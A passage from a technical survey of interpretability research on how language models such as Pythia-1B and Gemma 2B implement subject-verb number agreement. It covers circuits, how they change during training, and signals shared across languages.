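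Take a base sentence b ("The key to the cabinet") and a source sentence s ("The keys to the cabinet"). Let G be the average log probability difference, as before, taken here as the base sentence's verb minus the source sentence's. For any set of components C,

$$\text{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G^{b}} \qquad\qquad \text{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^{b} - G^{s}}$$

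In both numerators, the model runs on the base sentence. C ← avg sets C to its average over a dataset, and C ← s sets C to its values from the source sentence.

On 192 test pairs with a prepositional phrase, G is 3.48 on the base sentences and −3.48 on the source sentences. Replacing the activations of the 18 neurons and the head with their averages lowers G on the base sentences to 0.76, so necessity is (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48, or 78%. Replacing them with their activations from the source sentences lowers G to −2.29, which means the model now gives the other verb a higher probability. Sufficiency is therefore (3.48 + 2.29)/6.96, or 83%.

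Necessity measures the share of its preference that the model loses without the circuit, while the completeness score measures the share that remains. But the completeness score also subtracts the preference that remains after ablating every component under study. That preference is 0.58 here, so the completeness score would be (0.76 − 0.58)/(3.48 − 0.58), or 0.06. The circuit then looks nearly ideal, although the model keeps 22% of its preference without it.

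Sufficiency differs more from faithfulness, which is measured with everything outside the circuit switched off, including any rival source of information about the subject. In a sufficiency test, the rest of the model still runs on the base sentence, so the circuit's effect has to outweigh that of the other components. Yao and colleagues chose sufficiency because "everything else" is hard to define when the circuit is a single head.

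### What the eighteen neurons do

| Part | Position | Layers | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten neurons | Subject | 1 to 12 | Active on plural nouns |
| Head 7 of layer 13 (13.7) | Last token | 13 | Brings the number to the last token |
| Three neurons | Last token | 14 | Promote the matching verb form |
| Five neurons | Last token | 14 and 15 | Oppose the matching verb form |

The ten subject neurons are the plural detectors that supported the privative account of number in Pythia. For example, one neuron in layer 9 averages 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular ones and −0.09 on other words. Pythia's activation function never goes below about −0.17, so values near −0.1 mean the neuron is effectively off.

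Some neurons at the last token respond to plural subjects and others to singular ones. One in layer 14 has an average activation of 2.88 after plural subjects and −0.06 after singular ones, and it promotes "are", "were" and "have". Another is active only after singular subjects and promotes "is", "was" and "has". Solinsky and Pakhomov's features suggested the same pattern in Pythia-70M, where only plural nouns are marked but singular and plural verbs have separate signals.

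Oddly, five of the eight neurons at the last token weaken the model's preference for the right verb. Ablating all five makes that preference about 25% stronger. A circuit chosen only for a high necessity score would probably leave them out, but Yao and colleagues kept them because they wanted to describe what the model does.

### How they drew the scope

The circuit comes from a restricted part of the model, which Yao and colleagues call its scope: MLP layers 1 to 12 at the subject, head 13.7, and MLP layers 14 and 15 at the last token. The choice of head determines the layer boundaries. Head 13.7 can use only the output of earlier layers, and because Pythia runs each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, the first neurons that the head's output can affect are in layer 14.

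Treating all of the scope's neurons, about 115,000, as one circuit gives a necessity of 83% and a sufficiency of 88%, so the 18 neurons do nearly as well. The researchers also left the circuit unchanged and gave the scope's other neurons values from random sentences whose subject had the opposite grammatical number. The preference for the right verb stayed at 3.54. This is close to a test of faithfulness, and the circuit passes it, but the test replaced only neurons within the scope.

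Yao and colleagues left the first MLP, layer 0, out of their circuit because ablating it does general damage. Averaging out that layer at the subject cuts the typical probability of the right verb by more than half, whereas averaging out layer 5 has almost no effect. They suggest that layer 0 creates the number signal and their circuit only transports it. This is plausible, and Hanna and colleagues had found that the link from the input words to the first MLP is essential in GPT-2. However, the drop in the verb's probability doesn't show which information the model lost. It may have lost the noun altogether, not just its number. The first step of the mechanism is therefore untested, as it is in Marks and colleagues' scoring.

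The researchers also dropped both occurrences of "the", where no neuron matters much. They dropped the preposition too, although some neurons matter there, and they say the circuit isn't the complete mechanism.

The researchers relied on judgement at several steps. They chose a single head after looking at earlier results. They ranked neurons by relevance patching and added a few found by another method, for a total of 21 candidates. Then they removed the least useful neuron three times, which left 18. The hand-picking probably changed little, because all 18 are among the 35 highest-scoring neurons under both relevance patching and integrated gradients. But another team might not end up with the same 18, and the procedure would need more work before anyone could apply it to a different task.

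### How much of the score comes from the head

Head 13.7 alone has a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%. Adding the 18 neurons raises these by only 11 and 15 percentage points. Fixing the head's output prevents the subject neurons from affecting the verb through that head, so the joint scores don't show whether those neurons feed into the head.

Path patching does test this, by measuring how much of one component's effect passes through another. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) applies the standard version to a different task. The experimenter first runs the original sentence with one head set to its value from the altered sentence and every other head frozen, and records the resulting value of a chosen later component. The experimenter then runs the original sentence again, changing only that later component to its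 recorded value.

Yao and colleagues use a simpler variant. They swap a neuron n at the subject and measure its sufficiency, then swap it again while preventing head h from picking up the change:

$$\text{Suff}(n \to h) = \text{Suff}(n) - \text{Suff}(n;\ h\ \text{blocked})$$

If a neuron's sufficiency is 10% normally and 3% with the head blocked, 7 percentage points of its effect pass through the head. For neurons at the last token, the researchers worked in the other direction, swapping the head and then restoring the neuron. They tested the 32 top-ranked neurons at each of three positions and found that most of these neurons connect to head 13.7 in the fully trained model.

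The subject neurons still look weaker than you would expect from the 78% and 83%. Reaching 50% on both measures takes about the top 31 neurons at the subject, so the ten in the circuit probably control less than half of the preference by themselves. The path is real, but it is narrowest at the head, and many weaker neurons also contribute before and after it.

### One direction in the head's output

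Head 13.7 produces a 256-dimensional vector at each position before the model maps it back into the residual stream. Yao and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to test whether the subject's grammatical number occupies all 256 dimensions or only a few.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the method because a concept need not line up with individual neurons. It is activation patching along a direction that the method learns. In the one-dimensional case:

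1. Start with a random direction v of length 1.
2. Run the model on both sentences of a pair and save the vectors x_b and x_s.
3. Run the base sentence again with x_b changed only along v:

$$x' = x_b + (x_s \cdot v - x_b \cdot v)\,v$$

4. Check whether the model now prefers the source sentence's verb, and adjust v by gradient descent to make this more likely. The model itself stays fixed.

In an invented two-dimensional example, v is (0.6, 0.8), x_b is (5, 5) and x_s is (−2, 4). The components of x_b and x_s along v are 7 and 2, so x′ is (5, 5) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1). Its component along v is now 2, matching x_s, and it keeps the component of x_b perpendicular to v.

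The search optimises the same outcome that it measures, so it could find a direction that controls the verb but that the model doesn't normally use. Geiger and colleagues checked for a related problem by running DAS on untrained networks. It found nothing in small ones, but in networks with far more hidden units than inputs it found directions that controlled the output, because there was so much random structure to search.

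In Pythia-1B the evidence is better than that. Yao and colleagues trained the direction on 400 pairs and tested it on 192 others, three times from different starting points:

| Part of head 13.7 | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 dimensions | 67% | 68% |
| The learned direction | 71% | 71% |
| The other 255 dimensions | −5% | −3% |

Averaging out the learned direction removes as much of the preference as averaging out the whole head. That result matters more than the swap, because averaging out a direction the model didn't use would make no difference. The slightly negative scores mean that the other 255 dimensions, if anything, work a little against agreement. A head in Gemma 2B also carries number along a single direction.

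### Other constructions and real text

Yao and colleagues found the circuit using only sentences with a prepositional phrase, then tested it on other kinds:

| Test sentences | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
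| Simple | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia text | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

The circuit passes this test, which was missing from Marks and colleagues' comparison of constructions. It even works on simple sentences, where the subject is the last token and no information has to move between positions. This counts against Finlayson and colleagues' idea of a separate mechanism for adjacent verbs, at least in this model.

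Activation values from one construction can also control agreement in another. Setting the circuit to values from a subject relative clause gives 97% sufficiency on prepositional sentences, compared with 84% for values from other prepositional sentences. Values from simple sentences give 59%, perhaps because the activations differ when the subject is also the last token.

Changing the words makes little difference to sufficiency, which is 82% for 13 new subject nouns and 85% for 36 new verb pairs such as "runs" and "run". The verb result partly answers Newman and colleagues' complaint about hand-picked verbs. Adding adjectives and opening phrases leaves sufficiency between 81% and 88%.

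When an adverb comes before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency drops to 42%, and the model still prefers the original verb after the swap. Yao and colleagues suspect that the neurons at the last token are specific to predictions that directly follow a noun phrase. That fits the table, where every example is a complete noun phrase, including "The guard that the doctor liked", and it fits the features in Marks and colleagues' circuits that are active at the end of a noun phrase. After an adverb, the model may use other neurons to read the same signal or another head to fetch it, but nobody has tested which.

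The tests cover less variety than the term "real text" implies. All 80 Wikipedia sentences begin with "The", nearly all continue with the subject and a preposition, and the verb is always a form of "be" or "have". The distractor is always singular in both sets of relative clauses. The researchers didn't test verbs inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers"), the construction in which Pythia-70M's circuit differed most from the others.

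### The circuit keeps changing after the model has learned the rule

Pythia's developers saved each model at many points in training, from step 0 to step 143,000. Up to step 512, Pythia-1B gets under 2% of pairs right, because it always gives the singular verb a higher probability than the plural. It gets 99% right by step 2,000, or 1.4% of the way through training, and 94.8% at the end.

To follow the circuit, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject for each checkpoint and counted how many they needed, from the top down, for necessity and sufficiency both to reach 50%. They also scored every head at the last token by the lower of its two measures:

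| Step | Subject neurons needed | Head 15.7 | Head 15.2 | Head 13.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

Nearly all the shrinking happens by step 18,000. After that the count goes up and down, but a difference between 21 and 41 means little because the researchers interpolated between powers of two. With a threshold of 70% instead of 50%, Pythia-1B's count rises again at the end of training, possibly because the finished model relies more on neurons at the last token.

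The subject neurons are more stable than the heads. The 21 that were enough at step 18,000 were all among the 42 at step 8,000, when head 15.7 was still the main head. Of those 21, 18 are still in the final set of 31. Path patching shows that the same neurons act first through head 15.7 and later in training through head 13.7. The neurons needn't have changed for this to happen, because they write to the residual stream, which heads in any later layer can read.

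Head 13.7 also changes where it reads during training. At step 2,000, it reads almost nothing from the preposition. By the end, what it reads there has about half as much effect as what it reads at the subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a similar relay through the token after the subject in Pythia-70M. In Pythia-1B, at least for this head, the direct route from the subject forms first and the relay is added later.

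The move from layer 15 to layer 13 may help because it leaves two MLP layers to act on the head's signal. Layer 15 is the last layer, so no neuron can process the output of its heads. However, other models don't show the same move, which suggests that this isn't the general reason for it.

### Ten runs of a smaller model

The ten Pythia-410M models differ only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. Their median accuracy is 96.9% at step 2,000 and 91.7% at the end of training. In the eight runs that trained normally, the number of subject neurons needed falls from between 345 and 766 to between 6 and 58. This early drop is very consistent across the eight runs, but in two of them the number later more than doubles from its lowest point.

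The leading head changes in six of the ten runs. The new leading head is in an earlier layer in three runs, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one. No run has the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

The remaining two runs, seeds 3 and 4, had loss spikes, meaning that their prediction error suddenly jumped partway through training. These give a rare view of a circuit being rebuilt:

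| | Step of the setback | Neurons needed at step 50,000 | Neurons needed at the end | In both sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 3 | 83,000 | 12 | 30 | 0 |
| Seed 4 | 123,000 | 35 | 255 | 1 |

Seed 3 continued to choose the right verbs, but none of its 12 neurons is in the final set. Seed 4 lost much of its ability and relearned it, but training ended before its circuit had shrunk again. Two runs are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a model can keep a behaviour while replacing the neurons that produce it, which no test of the model's output would reveal.

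Tigges and colleagues had followed agreement through training two years earlier, in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their circuits were made up of whole attention heads and MLP layers. They too found that models of different sizes learn a task after about the same amount of text, and that components continue to change afterwards. They saw no consistent trend in circuit size over time. This doesn't contradict the newer result, because an MLP layer stays in their circuit whether five or 500 of its neurons matter.

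Their best-known conclusion is that the algorithm stays the same while the components change. But they tested this only on the task of choosing which person in a sentence receives something, not on agreement. They also noted that Pythia-70M, the model in which Marks and colleagues found the first feature circuits, gets worse at agreement near the end of training.

### Following features with a crosscoder

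Neurons keep their identity from one checkpoint to the next, but SAE features don't. Two SAEs trained on two checkpoints learn two unrelated lists of features. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, solve this with a crosscoder, which is a single SAE trained on several checkpoints at once. With x_c as the activation at checkpoint c on the same token,

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{c} W_E^{c}\,x_c + b_E\Big) \qquad\qquad \hat{x}_c = W_D^{c}\,f + b_D^{c}$$

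The checkpoints share one list of feature activations, f, but each has its own encoder and decoder. The same feature can therefore point in different directions at different checkpoints. If a checkpoint doesn't use a feature, its decoder vector for that feature can have a length near zero.

Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. They estimated each feature's effect on agreement at each checkpoint by integrated gradients, as if setting the feature to zero, and converted the effects into shares:

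$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_{c'}|}$$

Some of the features that mattered most in Pythia, with their shares after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training:

| Feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plurals ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
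| Nouns formed from verbs ("reactions") | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features tend to respond to particular words or endings early in training, and to grammatical classes later. In OLMo, accuracy mostly levels off by 33 billion tokens, but the features keep changing up to 3 trillion. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, the top ten features for number agreement overlap more across languages at the end of training, mainly among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Most of Hindi's overlap with the others comes from features for punctuation and brackets.

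To test the shares, Bayazit and colleagues took the ten most important features on each kind of sentence, ablated them one at a time, and compared the damage at two checkpoints. Ranking the features by their shares nearly matched ranking them by relative damage, with average correlations of 0.945 in Pythia and 0.952 in OLMo. Comparing the lengths of the decoder directions gave lower correlations of 0.787 and 0.843.

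The preposition feature's share of 0.99 doesn't mean that it has a large effect, however, because a share doesn't measure size. Setting features to zero also identifies any feature that shifts the preference between the verbs, whether or not it carries the subject's number, and two of the top features in the final Pythia checkpoint respond to line breaks. The crosscoder is also least accurate for the finished model, which is the stage that other studies examine. Its reconstructions raise the loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion.

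The two studies of Pythia-1B may describe the same change. The checkpoint at 4 billion tokens is roughly step 2,000, when 555 neurons at the subject were needed to control half of the preference. If many of those neurons respond to particular nouns, and a few general plural detectors later replace them, the circuit would shrink as Yao and colleagues observed. They similarly suggest that the diffuse early circuit serves as a scaffold for a sparser one. A simple check would be to count how many different nouns activate each of the 555 neurons.

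## A shared number signal for English and Spanish in Gemma 2B

Nearly all the circuits so far come from English sentences. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, looked at whether a model uses the same components to choose a verb form in Spanish. In Gemma 2B it mostly does. One attention head brings the subject's number to the last token in both languages, and a direction found in that head's output on English sentences can change the number of a Spanish verb. (Gemma 2B is an 18-layer model from the first Gemma generation. The feature circuits described earlier came from its successor, Gemma-2-2B.)

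### Matching sentences in two languages

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) built the English sentence pairs for *CausalGym*, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks. They started from existing test suites with fewer than 50 items each, in which half the sentences are deliberately ungrammatical ("The author near the senators are good"). They kept only the grammatical sentences, cut them off before the verb, and replaced parts such as the subject and the distractor with slots that a program can fill from lists.

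Three of the tasks concern verb number. Ferrando and Costa-jussà used the one with a relative clause about the subject, and wrote Spanish sentences in the same style:

| | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| English | The executive that embarrassed the manager (has) | The executives that embarrassed the manager (have) |
| Spanish | El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante (era) | Los ingenieros que ayudaron al cantante (eran) |

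The Spanish means "The engineer who helped the singer was" and "The engineers who helped the singer were". GPT-4 supplied the nouns and verbs, and the researchers dropped every word that Gemma splits into several tokens. This filter was practical because Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens includes many whole words from languages other than English. The test therefore leaves out rarer words, whose grammatical number the model has to compute from several tokens.

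The two sets aren't quite equivalent. Only the subject noun changes in the English pair, but the article, the noun and the verb inside the clause all change in the Spanish one. Only "al cantante" separates the plural verb "ayudaron" from the missing verb. A model could therefore get the missing verb right by copying the number of the verb inside the clause, and patching at the last token wouldn't distinguish this from agreement with the subject.

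### Head 7 of layer 13

Ferrando and Costa-jussà first patched activations between the two sentences of each pair. In early layers, the vector at the subject noun has a large effect. In the middle layers, "that" and "embarrassed" also pick up the subject's number. Attention then moves the number to the last token at layer 13. Passing the number through "that" resembles how Pythia-70M passes it through the next token.

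Head 7 of layer 13 (L13H7) has the largest effect of any head at the last token, followed by L17H4. L17H4 attends mainly to the subject noun. L13H7 spreads its attention over the whole context, with a slight focus on a word printed in the paper as "what", presumably meaning "that". L13H7 could still pick up the subject's number, since earlier layers have already copied it to other positions, but the attention pattern alone doesn't show what the head takes from each position.

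One head in the last layer, L17H7, works against the correct verb. Patching in its output from a sentence with a singular subject makes the singular verb less likely. Ferrando and Costa-jussà don't explain why. Five neurons in Pythia-1B's circuit also work against the correct verb, so the effect isn't unique to Gemma 2B.

All three heads play the same parts in Spanish: L13H7 and L17H4 favour the right verb, and L17H7 opposes it.

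### What each component adds to the final scores

Patching measures a component's whole effect, including whatever it does by way of later components. Direct logit attribution measures only what a component itself adds to the final scores, which researchers call logits. It relies on the fact that the final vector at the last token is a sum of the components' outputs. The model gets each word's score by taking the dot product of that final vector with a fixed vector u for the word. A component's contribution to the gap between the right and wrong verbs is therefore

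$$\text{contribution}_c = f_c \cdot (u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}})$$

where f_c is the component's output at the last token. In an invented two-dimensional example, an MLP adds (2, 1), and the word vectors are (0.5, 0.2) for "has" and (0.1, 0.4) for "have". The difference between the word vectors is (0.4, −0.2), so the MLP contributes 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 towards "has". Gemma also rescales the final vector before it computes the scores. The formula leaves this out, so the contributions add up to the true gap only after the same rescaling.

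The method doesn't need a second sentence or an intervention, but it has two flaws. It gives no credit to a head that only passes the subject's number to a later neuron. For every singular subject, it also credits any component that always favours "has", even though that component carries no information about the subject. Averaging over equal numbers of singular and plural subjects fixes only the second flaw.

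In Gemma 2B, most of the direct contribution comes from the MLPs in layers 13 to 16, especially layer 13. The attention in layers 13 and 17 also contributes directly. Together with the patching results, this suggests that L13H7 brings the number to the last token and the MLPs at that position turn it into a preference for one verb form. Unlike Pythia, Gemma runs each layer's MLP after its attention, so L13H7 can affect the layer 13 MLP.

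### One neuron for both verb forms

Of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the layer 13 MLP, number 2069 contributes the most. It promotes plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative. This is possible because Gemma's MLPs are gated, like Llama's, so the activation is a product of two factors:

$$a = g(x \cdot w_{\text{gate}}) \times (x \cdot w_{\text{in}})$$

Here x is the MLP's input, and g plays the same role as Llama's SiLU. The first factor is either positive or close to zero, so it determines whether and how strongly the neuron is on. The second factor can be positive or negative.

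The output direction of neuron 2069 raises the scores of "are" and "were" and lowers those of "is", "was" and "has". If the first factor is 2 and the second is 3, the activation is 6 and the neuron favours plural verbs. If the second factor is −3 instead, the activation is −6 and the neuron favours singular verbs just as strongly. Pythia's activation function never goes far below zero, so each of its neurons can have a large effect in only one direction. This may be why Pythia-1B's circuit has separate neurons for singular and plural verbs.

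To see whether L13H7 could determine the sign, Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the dot product of the head's output with the neuron's w_in across the dataset. The product was negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones. Other influential neurons, including three in layer 16, showed a similar pattern. The head therefore pushes these neurons in the right direction. But other components also add to x, and the dot product doesn't measure how much of the activation comes from the head. Path patching, which Yao and colleagues used in Pythia-1B, would have measured that.

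For the verbs in the two datasets, which are present and past forms of "to be" and "to have", the neuron promotes plural forms when positive and singular forms when negative. This pattern does not extend to all verbs, since the words the neuron promotes most when negative include the plural verbs "sembrano" (Italian), "continúan" (Spanish) and "gardent" (French).

### Changing a Spanish verb with an English direction

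Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies the most. Ferrando and Costa-jussà applied it to the outputs of L13H7 at the last token, without labeling the subjects as singular or plural. The first principal component clearly separated singular from plural subjects in both languages.

They conclude that the head writes the subject's number into a one-dimensional subspace. The separation does not establish this, because the other dimensions could also carry the number. Yao and colleagues tested the remaining dimensions of their Pythia-1B head and found almost no effect, but there is no such test for L13H7.

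Number is the main thing that varies in this head's output. This is still informative, because the whole residual stream holds so much else that its largest source of variation usually has little to do with agreement. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts tested the first principal component of the residual stream in Pythia-1B on the same agreement task. Swapping it between the two sentences of a pair typically changed the odds between the verb forms by a factor of only 1.4, compared with about 750 for a direction trained to control the verb.

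The next test was whether the English direction has any effect in Spanish. With h as the head's output at the last token and v as the English direction, scaled to length 1, the experimenters replaced h with

$$h' = h \pm \alpha v$$

In the published version of the paper, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found v from 50 English examples and set α so that the added vector was as long as h. In a longer version, they took v from an English training set and chose α on validation examples. In both versions, adding the direction after a singular Spanish subject made the model prefer the plural verb on average, and subtracting it after a plural subject made the model prefer the singular verb.

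The English direction also affects Spanish verbs, which is better evidence of a shared signal than finding the same head in both languages. A head could carry number along a different direction for each language, but then changing the English one should have had little effect on Spanish. Using principal component analysis to find the direction also strengthens the evidence, because the method doesn't use the model's output and so couldn't have produced a direction merely because it controls the verb. Distributed alignment search, by contrast, trains a direction to change the output, and Arora, Jurafsky and Potts showed that it can even make a model choose between arbitrary words such as "dog" and "give".

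However, a vector as long as the head's entire output is a large addition, and the paper doesn't compare its effect with that of a random vector of the same length. The results are also averages, which could hide sentences where the verb didn't flip.

One example suggests that the change was fairly specific. Before steering, the ten most probable next tokens included "era", "es" and "fue", all singular forms of "to be". After steering, the plural forms "son" and "eran" and the word "no" replaced them. The other seven tokens stayed in the top ten, in a slightly different order.

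### Where the two languages differ

The last MLP, in layer 17, contributes notably more in Spanish than in English. It contains neurons specific to languages other than English, such as number 1138. This neuron uses its gate differently from neuron 2069:

| | After a singular subject | After a plural subject |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2069, layer 13 | Negative: promotes "is", "was", "has" | Positive: promotes "are", "were" |
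| Neuron 1138, layer 17 | Off | Negative: promotes plural verbs in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and French |

The output of L13H7 pushes the gate of neuron 1138 open after plural subjects and shut after singular ones. English and Spanish therefore share the head's signal, but some of the neurons that convert it into a verb form are language-specific.

Neuron 1138 promotes "sembrano" and "continúan", among other words. Neuron 2069 also promotes these two words when its activation is negative. After a plural subject its activation is positive, so it suppresses them even though they are plural. Neuron 1138 may partly correct for this. A simple test would be to remove neuron 1138 and measure the effect on these verbs.

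### Other models and more distant languages

The main agreement head in Pythia-1B is also head 7 of layer 13, but this is a coincidence. Reordering the heads within a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what the model computes, so a head's index has no meaning. Layer 13 is the third from last in Pythia-1B but the fifth from last in Gemma 2B. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, compare agreement heads across 29 languages but don't compare head positions between models. The important similarity is that both heads bring the subject's number to the last token, largely along one direction.

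The position of the main head differs even within the Gemma family. In the longer version of their paper, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a head with the same role at L22H6 in Gemma 7B and at L19H3 in Gemma-2-2B. The first principal component of each head's output again separated singular from plural subjects in both languages. But steering worked less well in Gemma-2-2B, where the English direction weakened the preference for the correct Spanish verb after both singular and plural subjects but fully reversed it only after plural ones.

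The result may be weaker because other heads also carry the subject's number to the last token, so steering one head leaves the signal from the others in place. In Kutsyk and colleagues' study of Gemma-2-2B, which used a different kind of relative clause, the number reached the last token at about layer 16, three layers before L19H3.

English and Spanish are also a favourable pair for finding shared components, because both usually mark plural nouns with an -s and the test sentences line up almost word for word, with "que" in place of "that". The shared signal could come from a general representation of grammatical number or from these similarities. The test covers a single construction with only third-person subjects, so it doesn't show how the model produces the right Spanish verb form for each person, such as "soy" ("I am") or "eres" ("you are"). Still, one clear case is enough to show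 that a model needn't learn a separate agreement mechanism for every language.

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in 15 languages and four models, none of them Gemma. They used distributed alignment search to learn a direction for a grammatical contrast in one language, then swapped activations along it in others. Some of the languages lack verb agreement, but among those that have it, directions for verb number transferred. The effect was larger than in a control that replaced the verbs with unrelated words such as "dog" and "run". Transfer was weaker between languages that were less similar grammatically, so the close match between English and Spanish in Gemma 2B is a poor guide to how much the model shares between less similar languages.

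## Agreement heads and grammatical features across many languages

In Gemma 2B, a direction found on English sentences could change the number of a Spanish verb. Other studies have looked for shared machinery in many more languages, but "shared" can mean at least three things:

- **Location:** the same heads, neurons or features matter in both languages.
- **Attention pattern:** the same head also attends to the same kind of word in both.
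- **Transfer:** an intervention learned in one language changes the verb in the other.

A shared location doesn't guarantee transfer, because a head could carry the subject's number along a different direction in each language.

### Counting shared neurons

Early evidence was about where in the model agreement is processed. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, translated Finlayson and colleagues' sentences into French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They applied the same measure of a neuron's effect to multilingual BERT and XGLM, a multilingual model that processes text from left to right. For each language and construction, they listed the 30 neurons with the largest effects, then counted how many neurons pairs of lists had in common.

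"Neurons" here are again entries in the layers' output vectors. XGLM has 25,600, so two random lists of 30 neurons would share 0.04 on average. The overlap between languages in XGLM was well above that, but much lower than the overlap between constructions within one language. In multilingual BERT, languages rarely shared neurons. Mueller and colleagues concluded that most agreement neurons are specific to one language, even though the languages they studied were mostly close relatives of English.

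The effects were nevertheless spread over the layers in much the same way in each language. Two languages can therefore use the same layers but different neurons, so the amount of sharing depends on whether layers or neurons are compared.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) compared far more languages, using Gemma-3-4B. The researchers gave the model grammatical and ungrammatical versions of whole sentences and kept the 1% of units whose activation size at the last token differed most between the two versions. For subject-verb agreement, the overlap in these units ranged from 72% for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero for pairs such as Tamil and Breton. Across 57 languages, the overlap was greater between languages with more similar grammar.

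When they included other kinds of agreement, English shared 10% of its units with Russian and 2.2% with Chinese. Two random selections would share about 1%, so the Chinese figure is barely above chance. (Chinese verbs don't agree with their subjects, so that comparison concerned pronouns and the classifiers that link numbers to nouns.)

Units chosen this way may respond to an error after it occurs rather than help choose the verb. Ablating them in English did reduce accuracy, by an average of 7.6 percentage points across seven models, compared with 1.7 points for random units. But Kryvosheieva and colleagues didn't test whether the units that two languages share are the ones that affect accuracy.

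### Conjugating verbs in 29 languages

Gidi and colleagues measured the effects of attention heads instead. They tested six models with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Every prompt follows the pattern "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]", translated into the language under test, and the model must supply the verb form. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the pronoun, contrasting "I" with "you", "I" with "he", "we" with "they", or "he" with "they". Only the contrast between "he" and "they" changes just the number.

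They started with 34 languages and applied three filters, separately for each model:

1. Keep a verb only if its two forms differ in just the last token. Spanish "meto" ("I put") and "metes" ("you put") pass, because the model splits them into "met" + "o" and "met" + "es". "Conozco" and "conoces" ("know") fail, because they diverge earlier.
2. Keep a prompt only if the model gives the right form.
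3. Keep a language only if at least 50 prompts remain.

This left 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, four whose verbs don't change in these contrasts (Chinese, Danish, Norwegian Bokmål and Swedish), and English, whose verbs change only for "he".

Patching then works as before. The model runs on a base prompt b, such as one ending in "Yo met", with one head's output taken from a source prompt s, ending in "Tú met". Let L be a token's raw score, y_b the right ending for the base prompt ("-o") and y_s the right ending for the source prompt ("-es"). The first of two measures, target-logit recovery, is the average rise in the score of y_s:

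$$M_{\text{target}}(h) = \text{mean}\left[L^{h \leftarrow s}(y_s) - L^{b}(y_s)\right]$$

Minimal-pair recovery uses the gap between the two endings, D, which is the average of L(y_s) − L(y_b):

$$M_{\text{pair}}(h) = \frac{D^{h \leftarrow s} - D^{b}}{D^{s} - D^{b}}$$

Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, this is Yao and colleagues' sufficiency for a single head. Some invented scores show how the measures differ:

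| Run | Score of "-es" | Score of "-o" | D | Target-logit recovery | Minimal-pair recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source prompt ("tú") | 12 | 8 | 4 | | |
| Base prompt ("yo") | 7 | 11 | −4 | | |
| Base prompt, head A patched | 9 | 11 | −2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Base prompt, head B patched | 9 | 13 | −4 | 2 | 0 |

Head A moves the model towards the other ending, while head B raises the scores of both endings equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Only minimal-pair recovery distinguishes the two heads, but it can't be used for Swedish, where "talar" ("speak") is correct after every pronoun and there is no second ending to compare. Target-logit recovery still works for Swedish, because changing the pronoun can raise or lower the score of the one correct form.

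### Comparing maps of head importance

Gidi and colleagues arranged each language's head scores in a grid of layers and heads, took absolute values, and correlated the grids between languages. They compared only grids with the same model, contrast and patching direction, so the same position in two grids always refers to the same head.

Suppose a model has four heads, with scores of 0.6, 0.1, 0 and 0 in one language and 0.5, 0, 0.1 and 0 in another. The correlation is 0.95, although the second most important head differs between the two languages. A high correlation therefore mainly means that the strongest heads are the same. Taking absolute values also hides the sign, so a head that promotes the correct form in one language and suppresses it in the other would count as shared.

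These are the average correlations under minimal-pair recovery between languages whose verbs agree:

| Contrast | Patching from the first to the second | Patching from the second to the first |
|---|---|---|
| "You" and "I" | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| "He" and "I" | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| "They" and "we" | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| "They" and "he" | 0.56 | 0.54 |

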